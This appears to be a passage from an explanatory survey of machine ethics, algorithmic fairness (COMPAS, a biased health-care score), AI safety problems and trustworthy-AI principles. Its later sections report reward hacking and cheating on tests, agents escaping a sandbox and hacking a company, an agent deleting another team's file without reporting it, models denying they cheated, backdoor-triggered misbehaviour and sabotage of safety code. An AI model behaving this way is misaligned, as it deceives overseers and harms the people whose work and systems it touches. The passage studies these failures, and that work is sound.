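| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 30 | 18 |
| Total flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

The score flags people who will not reoffend more than twice as often in group 1 as in group 2, even though it catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are right equally often. This happens because group 1 has more reoffenders. The score therefore makes more correct flags in that group and, since its flags are right equally often, more wrong ones too. Those wrong flags are spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

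A court could try to even this out by flagging more people in group 2. If it wrongly flagged 28 of the 70 non-reoffenders there, the rate would be 40 per cent in both groups. But if it still caught only 18 reoffenders, only 39 per cent of the 46 people flagged in group 2 would reoffend. A flag would then indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group, and 16 more people would be wrongly flagged without any gain in safety.

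The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2016 that this conflict is general. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. The share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged is then:

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

For group 1 this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 per cent. For group 2 it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 17 per cent. If p differs between two groups while v and c are the same, the result must also differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone.

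Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in the same year for scores with many levels. If a given score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, then average scores must differ between the groups for reoffenders, non-reoffenders or both. The only exceptions are perfect prediction and groups that reoffend at the same rate.

These proofs show that someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, not that fairness is impossible. The choice should probably depend on what happens to the people who are flagged. If a flag keeps someone in jail, a wrong flag does serious harm, and it matters a great deal if one group is wrongly flagged more often. If a flag leads to help with housing or work, missing someone who needs it may be the worse mistake.

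### What measurement gained and lost

Machine ethics had lacked shared tests, and these two episodes supplied some. Researchers could now compare moral preferences across countries, or calculate whether changing a program made its error rates more equal between groups. Fairness research grew quickly, partly because engineers can design a program to meet a precise definition. These tests did not require a machine to reason about right and wrong, so a program with equal error rates is at most an implicit ethical agent.

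The measurements also left out part of each moral question. The Moral Machine covered whom a car should kill, but not how fast it should drive past a school or whether the people who gain from driverless cars are the ones who bear the risk. The COMPAS debate was about how to distribute errors, and mostly left aside whether a court should lock someone up for a crime they have not committed, based on a prediction that is wrong about four times in ten.

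Even the figures for reoffending are less reliable than they look, because they count arrests, not crimes. In the example, 50 people reoffend in group 1 and 30 in group 2. A court would see the same figures if 60 people in each group committed new crimes and the police arrested 50 of them in group 1 and 30 in group 2. The apparent conflict between standards would then come from policing, not from any difference in the groups' behavior. No formula can detect this from the arrest records alone. A similar problem affected an American health-care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure their need.

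More recent work on fairness has had to address language models, which answer many kinds of questions and may never produce a risk score. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues objected that fairness tests usually reward a model for treating every group the same, which can be a mistake. Compulsory military service in the United States applies by law to men and not to women, so a model that treats the sexes identically will misstate the law. They tested ten models and found that methods for reducing bias could make them worse at recognising such differences.

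Takemoto's 2026 test has the opposite fault on social status. The human averages favour people of high status, so treating rich and poor alike moves a model further from those averages. Yet 84.7 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore status when given that option.

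## What changed when machines learned from data?

COMPAS could inherit the biases of arrest records although nobody had programmed it to, and the same can happen in any system that learns from data. As with the bank's loan model, the designers of such a system choose the data, a training method and an objective, which is a number that measures success, such as the share of past cases the system predicts correctly. They do not choose the weights that determine the system's behaviour.

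Some learned systems are easy to check. A doctor could review all 18 cases that the Andersons' MedEthEx might receive. But a large neural network may have billions of weights, and nobody can list the inputs it will receive. The methods roboticists developed for ethical machines do not transfer well to such a network. A model checker needs a description simple enough to explore completely, and a lawyer can spot a mistake in a SLEEC rule only by reading it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that some software safety engineering applies to AI but warns that engineers cannot rely on it alone.

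### A score that predicted the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to identify the patients who seem likely to need the most care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider the programme for other patients above the 55th percentile.

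The software did not use race, but at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

The cause was the label, the outcome that a system learns to predict. The designers wanted to predict who would need care, but no database records need as a single number. Insurers record costs, so the designers used the next year's costs instead. This was reasonable, since sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

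The software reproduced this difference accurately. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the score roughly met the standard of fairness that Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS. But as a prediction of need, it treated the two groups unequally.

The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase measures the size of the gap, but a new model could not be expected to match it, because the simulation used health records from the year that the score was supposed to predict.

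A more practical experiment trained three new models in the same way, with a different label for each:

| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

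Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme, and the selected patients accounted for more of the illness. They also accounted for less of the total spending, which is a disadvantage for a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

Checking the software against a rule would not have revealed the problem. The obvious rule is that software must not use race, and this software did not. Such a rule can even make matters worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) compared two models of cancer risk in a setting where family history was recorded less reliably for Black patients. The model that ignored race underestimated their risk. Black patients made up 66.1 per cent of the half of patients it ranked as higher risk, compared with 74.4 per cent for the model that took race into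 account.

Human review raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those doctors enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

The fault could be corrected once it was found. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess to 7,758, a cut of 84 per cent, without any change to the training method or an added rule about race.

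### Patterns that were true only in the data

A model can also learn the wrong pattern from an accurate label. In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a neural network was the most accurate. Another system learned readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

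The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment meant that fewer of them died. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent these patients home without that treatment. The researchers could delete a bad rule if they could read it, but they could not tell what else the neural network had learned. Because of this opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a model gives the answers it does, they decided against using the network on patients, although it was their most accurate system.

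Other patterns that hold in one place fail in another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. The model trained on data from both gave a new X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without about 93 per cent of the time when the X-rays came from those institutions. With X-rays from a third hospital, it did so about 82 per cent of the time.

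One likely reason is that a network could recognise where an X-ray came from. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one institution showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from the other, so recognising the institution was a useful shortcut. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the conditions of its use. Testing on more X-rays from the first two institutions could not expose the shortcut, because it also worked on those.

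### From superintelligence to safety engineering

Some researchers in machine ethics had worried about badly chosen objectives for years, but in far more powerful machines. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so start an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing in the early 2000s about how to make such a machine friendly to people. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky retold a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the American army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network passed its tests but failed in use because it had learned to recognise the weather. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. Yudkowsky worried that a powerful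 machine could seem friendly during training for a similarly irrelevant reason.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in 2003, a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give the machine a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.

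In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm imagined an immensely powerful genie that asks for a moral theory and then follows it literally. If told to minimise suffering, it could kill everything capable of suffering, and if told to maximise pleasure, it might rewire people's brains. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that human values are too complex to write down directly. They thought it more promising to work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

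In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (Yampolskiy, 2013), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy rejected machine ethics altogether. He thought machines should not make moral decisions because people disagree about ethics, so he opposed building what Moor called full ethical agents. He wanted researchers to develop machines that could prove they were safe, even while improving themselves, and to confine any that might be dangerous.

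Yampolskiy was right that a machine can be safe even if nobody has settled what is moral. But nobody knew how to prove that a self-improving machine was safe, so his alternative was at least as far from practice as the moral theories he rejected. None of these writers could run an experiment on a superintelligence, so their arguments were hard to test, and engineers could easily ignore them.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

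In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) kept the worry about objectives but left out superintelligence. They thought that invoking extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. Four of the six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and two later helped to found Anthropic.

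"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary robot that cleans an office to illustrate five problems. Most of the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

The first problem is side effects. Suppose the robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and a vase is in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will knock it over if that saves a second. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could still damage sockets, walls and people's papers. Users of Weld and Etzioni's software agents faced the same difficulty in 1994, because they had to list everything they wanted to protect.

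A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the room. The simplest version subtracts from the reward the distance d(s, s₀) between the room's present state s and its original state s₀. But the robot would then also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still. Standing still can do damage too, though, for example if the robot is carrying something heavy.

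*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses a small computer game to test whether an agent avoids side effects. The agent earns reward only for reaching its goal. A separate score, which the agent never sees, deducts 5 points if it leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves one in a corner, where the box can't be moved back. Two leading learning agents of the time could not satisfactorily solve this game or others like it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that to avoid side effects, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it, including things that don't affect its reward. This is close to what machine ethicists had wanted, so one of the most practical problems in AI safety is closely related to the older field's aims.

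The second problem is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot could pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It had already happened in practice when a program meant to evolve an electronic circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

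Amodei and colleagues suggested several partial remedies. Designers can cap the reward, though a robot could still collect the maximum by closing its eyes. They can combine several measures, which are harder to cheat all at once. They can also set trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and stop any system that exploits one.

The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when good supervision takes too much time. Someone who inspected the office for several hours could judge the robot's work well, but training may require thousands of judgements. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask about every object. Amodei and colleagues proposed using a small number of careful human judgements to train a second model, which would predict the rest.

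In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and his colleagues describe how a person spent less than an hour teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing the better of two video clips about 900 times. Developers have since used versions of this method to train chatbots. It reduces the human effort needed for oversight but does not prevent reward hacking. In the same research, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

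The fourth problem is safe exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error must try new ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Developers can avoid much of this danger by letting software agents practise in closed test environments, as long as the agents cannot get out. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A British evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

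The last problem is distribution shift. The robot might learn cleaning methods in an office that would be dangerous on a factory floor. Ideally, it would recognise that its surroundings had changed. More varied training data helps, but no data set covers every condition in which people will use a system.

Ten years later, none of the five problems has a general solution, and all still occur. Amodei and colleagues also underestimated one danger. They thought systems that only make recommendations had relatively little potential to cause harm. The health-care software only produced a score, but by industry estimates, tools like it are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

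### How often current agents cheat

Reward hacking is easier to study now than in 2016, because AI agents do real programming and office work that automatic checks can score. But it is still hard to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, so it plants detectable shortcuts in programming tasks, much like the trip wires that Amodei and colleagues proposed.

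In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing results for 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The figure for each model is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The rates range from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent:

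| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of Google DeepMind's models differ by more than 50 percentage points, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating. But even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that did a million tasks would cheat in 8,000 of them.

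Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a Gray Swan case in which an agent had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Weld and Etzioni had worried about almost the same request in 1994.

Such failures also happen outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported, including 622 destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories, so they are poor evidence of how common each failure is.

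Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. They cheated by, for instance, searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test's files. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the instructions. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's own systems.

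Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not reliable either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In one experiment, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Rejecting the cheat protected only partly, as 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The cheating carried over to new tasks, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared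 with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. A company that catches a cheat may therefore need to hide it from its other agents as well as reject it.

### How bad code produced bad answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a failure much harder to foresee than reward hacking, which at least has an obvious connection to the reward. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

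The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as its wishes or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included dangerous advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans, though nothing in the training examples recommended any of this.

Training on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the examples said they needed it for a security class. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

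In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The resulting model gave harmful answers when the marker was present but almost never otherwise. A tester who did not know about the marker would probably have called the model safe.

A later paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), offers a plausible explanation. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's models that was associated with morally dubious characters in the text the models had originally learned from. Training on bad examples made this pattern stronger. When the researchers strengthened it artificially, the models gave more harmful answers, and when they weakened it, the models gave fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely repaired the model.

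The training seems to have brought out a general character instead of teaching one narrow fault. A villain would hide flaws in a customer's code, so a model that imitates a villain fits the examples well. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, found that the general fault was more stable and easier to learn than one confined to a single subject.

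Reward hacking can have the same effect. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks like those Anthropic used in training. It then behaved worse in other ways, and in 12 per cent of attempts it sabotaged code meant for safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This fits the explanation about character, since a permitted shortcut is no longer a sign of dishonesty. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training also went on to more serious misbehaviour.

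### What learning gained, and why it needs outside limits

Learning solved a problem that had defeated most rule-based ethical machines, which was how to get from an ordinary situation to the facts that a rule needs. Most of the machines in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey needed a person to prepare their input, and Arkin's governor had no good way to recognise a civilian. A current agent can start from a request in everyday language, a photograph or a folder of files. Nobody has to give it a list of every vase, because it has learned from a vast amount of text that people mind when their things get broken. (Whether this counts as moral knowledge is a separate matter.)

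An agent can have this information and still act against it, and its developers can't find out whether it will by reading a rule. They can test it, but the X-ray networks passed tests at the hospitals that supplied their training data, and the model with the hidden marker would have passed almost any test that left the marker out. They can also instruct or question the agent, but its responses come from the same training that may have gone wrong.

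A limit outside the model does not depend on the model's training. An agent without permission to delete another team's files can't delete them, whether its objective was wrong, its surroundings changed or it learned to imitate a villain. The designer doesn't need to know which happened. But someone must be able to state the boundary in advance, so such limits work better for controlling file access than for ensuring fairness.

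Problems like the one in the health-care score call for a check that uses information the objective leaves out. Comparing scores with costs showed almost nothing wrong, but comparing them with patients' illnesses revealed the bias. Such a check must also be kept out of training. If developers trained a model to pass Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, it might learn to behave well in those and cheat elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

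## How did trust become the goal?

Few people can test an AI system the way Gray Swan does, so a patient or loan applicant has to take somebody's word that it works properly. From about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies tried to offer some assurance by publishing ethical principles for AI, and by 2019 the European Union was calling its aim "trustworthy AI".

### The wave of principles

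One of the first well-known lists of AI principles came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In January 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers agreed on 23 principles covering subjects from research funding to superintelligence.

In 2018 Luciano Floridi and others in AI4People, a European project, compared several lists of ethical principles for AI and found that they resembled the four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. AI4People added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

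In May 2019, 42 countries adopted principles drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The principles include fairness, transparency, safety and accountability.

The European Union's list came from a group of experts whom the European Commission had appointed. They received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented the final version in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an AI system should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements:

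- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** it protects personal data and uses data of good quality.
- **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with AI, what its limits are and why it reached a decision.
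- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** it benefits all people, including future generations, and does not damage the environment.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine it, and people can get redress.

After a trial run, the group turned the seven requirements into a checklist for developers in July 2020. An implicit ethical agent could meet all of them, because none requires a machine to reason about right and wrong.

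Trust also had an economic purpose. The European Commission's experts argued in their December 2018 draft that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) quotes a 2020 paper in which the Commission blamed a lack of trust for holding AI back. There was some evidence for this. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) reports that distrust among doctors and patients was one reason AI for medical imaging had not spread widely.

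### What 84 documents agreed on

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including the German commission's report on driverless cars. Of these, 88 per cent appeared after 2016. Companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own.

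The researchers sorted the contents into eleven principles:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Doing good | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appears in every document, but the first five each appear in more than half. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because each principle covers many different demands. In some documents, for example, transparency meant that companies should disclose their source code, and in others that they should disclose a system's limitations.

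Jobin and colleagues found disagreement about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to put them into practice. Data protection offices and non-profit groups mostly wanted audits, while companies tended to suggest technical solutions. Some documents held developers responsible for what an AI system does, and others named whole institutions or the industry. The documents even disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

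In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe and ProPublica could both have agreed on the principle that risk scores must be fair and still disagreed about whether the COMPAS scores were. Principles can also conflict with each other. Collecting more data about more kinds of people may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people control over their own data. It remained unclear which principle should come first.

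Only a minority of the documents mentioned trust, and not all of those called for more of it. One warned against trusting AI too much, and a few suggested that public trust might reduce scrutiny of the companies that make AI.

### Why principles may not be enough

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the resemblance to medical ethics was misleading. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he argued that principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

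Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. A software company's main duty is to its shareholders, and the people its software scores may not be its customers. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, partly in response to terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for instance, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. Hospitals have ethics committees and other proven ways to apply principles to particular cases. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, whereas someone expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery can go on writing software.

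Some evidence supports this last point. Mittelstadt cites a 2018 study in which the association's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of research on professional codes found that merely having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

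This evidence counts only against unenforced principles. Medical ethics also began badly. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and respect for patients' autonomy became important much later. AI principles might improve too, especially if they are enforced. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and having independent auditors check for ethical problems. Mittelstadt also wanted people to question a company's whole business, not just its engineers' conduct.

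A harsher criticism is that many principles were never meant to change anything. Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company publishes principles to improve its reputation or keep regulators away and then carries on as before. Mittelstadt found this charge hard to dismiss, because signing a vague code requires little of a company and gives politicians a reason not to pass laws. But motives are difficult to prove, and a company may sincerely believe in principles it fails to follow, so a better test is whether it has ever given up something profitable because of them.

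The main defence of principles is that they can be a first step towards law. This happened in the European Union, where, according to *Keep Trusting*, the experts' guidelines inspired the proposal for the AI Act. Smuha and Morandini call the move from guidelines to a legal framework an important milestone. Mittelstadt accepted in 2019 that the principled approach would count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. By that standard the European guidelines achieved something, but this is a weak defence of lists that companies wrote for themselves and that no law followed.

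### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People can trust a system that is not trustworthy, meaning that it does not deserve their trust. Hospitals used the health-care score to choose patients for extra help, although it often missed the sickest ones. People can also distrust something that deserves their trust, and being open with them does not always help. Britain tried to reassure the public about animal experiments by requiring detailed annual reports to Parliament, but Laux and colleagues note that this seems only to have increased mistrust of scientists. They add that distrust can be reasonable even when most people don't share it, as when a group that has suffered discrimination doubts assurances that satisfy everyone else.

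People can rely on something they don't trust. Someone who claims welfare benefits, for example, relies on the agency's software because there is no other way to get the money. The number of people who use an AI system is therefore poor evidence of how many trust it.

Some philosophers use "trust" in a narrower sense that excludes machines. If a lift stops between floors, it has failed the people who relied on it, but it would be odd to say that it betrayed them. A friend who breaks a promise to someone does betray them, because the friend knew what they expected and chose to do otherwise. On this view, a machine without intentions can be reliable, but only the people and institutions behind it can be trustworthy.

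*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in a way that does not require the machine to have real intentions. A person trusts an AI model if they believe it can keep to a contract, meaning a statement of what the model should do, and accept the risk that it will not. There is no trust if nothing is at stake. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact keep to the contract. For example, a loan officer trusts a credit score if they expect it to predict who will repay and use it knowing that it could be wrong.

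This definition is useful because it requires people to say what they trust a system to do. The loan officer might trust the score to predict repayment but not to treat ethnic groups equally. Jacovi and colleagues point out that each of the European Union's seven requirements could serve as the basis for a contract. They also make the contract depend on context. The X-ray networks, for instance, would have met their contracts better at some hospitals than at others.

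The philosophers could still be right. Jacovi and colleagues reserve the word "trust" for machines that users think of as having intentions, and accept that "reliance" may be the right word for the rest. If users are mistaken about the intentions, the philosophers can say the trust is mistaken too. But the new definition is more useful in practice, because researchers can test whether a system keeps to a stated contract without deciding whether it has a mind.

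### When is trust warranted?

People can have bad reasons for believing that a system will keep to a contract. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that this is true of contractual trust in general, because a person's beliefs about a system may have nothing to do with how trustworthy it is.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because it has an attractive screen. The tool may well be good, since a company that can afford skilled designers can probably afford skilled engineers too. But the doctor would trust it just as much if its diagnoses got worse, so the trust is unwarranted. They propose an experiment to detect this:

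1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again. The more it follows the change, the more of it was warranted.

Trust in a system can be warranted by its reasoning or by its record. Once the pneumonia researchers had read the rule about asthma, their distrust of the system that had learned it was warranted. They could judge the neural network only by its record, and a record is useful only if the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Reasoning does not help everyone, because a patient who knows no medicine cannot tell whether a clearly explained diagnosis makes sense.

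*Trust in AI* (2022) puts much more weight on behaviour. It proposes a score for how likely a model is to keep to a given contract, based on the available evidence about its behaviour. Its subtitle claims that interpreting a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with it as a black box is both. The first claim is plausible, since people trust many things they do not understand. But interaction does not seem sufficient, since the model with the hidden marker would probably have earned a high score.

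### Too much trust and too little

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. As an invented example, suppose a tool interprets 90 per cent of adults' X-rays correctly but only 60 per cent of children's. A doctor working alone gets 80 per cent right for both. With 100 adults and 100 children, the results depend on when the doctor follows the tool:

| The doctor follows the tool | Adults correct | Children correct | Total correct |
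|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Never | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| For adults only | 90 | 80 | 170 |

A doctor who always follows the tool trusts it too much, which researchers call misuse, and would do better without it. A doctor who never follows it makes the opposite error, disuse, and misses ten correct results for adults. Knowing the tool's average accuracy of 75 per cent would not help the doctor avoid either error, because the average doesn't show that accuracy differs between adults and children.

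Doctors therefore need to know which of the tool's answers to believe. Jacovi and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. The model becomes useful if an explanation reveals which kinds of case it gets right. A confidence score can serve the same purpose by estimating how likely each answer is to be correct. But someone has to check the scores too. About nine in ten of the answers marked 90 per cent should be right, and this may stop being true when another hospital starts using the tool.

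### What the experiments found

Showing that explanations improve people's trust in practice is harder. Afroogh and colleagues reviewed 329 papers on trust in AI and classed 53 under explainability and transparency, but only 17 under measuring and certifying trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models, despite understanding some of the mathematics. They also cite a case in which a tool's interface could make doctors more confident but not significantly more accurate.

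Many experiments also use tasks in which nothing is at stake. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven sets of language tasks that researchers commonly used to study explanations, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for trust to matter. If people can easily see the right answer, asking whether they trust the model reveals very little.

Studies of government services are closer to real decisions. Laux and colleagues reviewed 33 empirical papers on these services and found mixed results. In one study, people forecasting political events or new crimes gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human expert's, and making the algorithm more transparent had little effect. In another, Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic judge. These findings may be compatible, because someone can accept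 a program's forecast without wanting it to judge them.

Trust also varied with the task. Japanese participants trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on taxes or waste sorting. More of them preferred a nursing-care plan made with AI to one made without it when they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. That preference is reasonable if the human can correct mistakes, but Laux and colleagues warn that this assurance might raise trust even when the human has little or no influence on the outcome.

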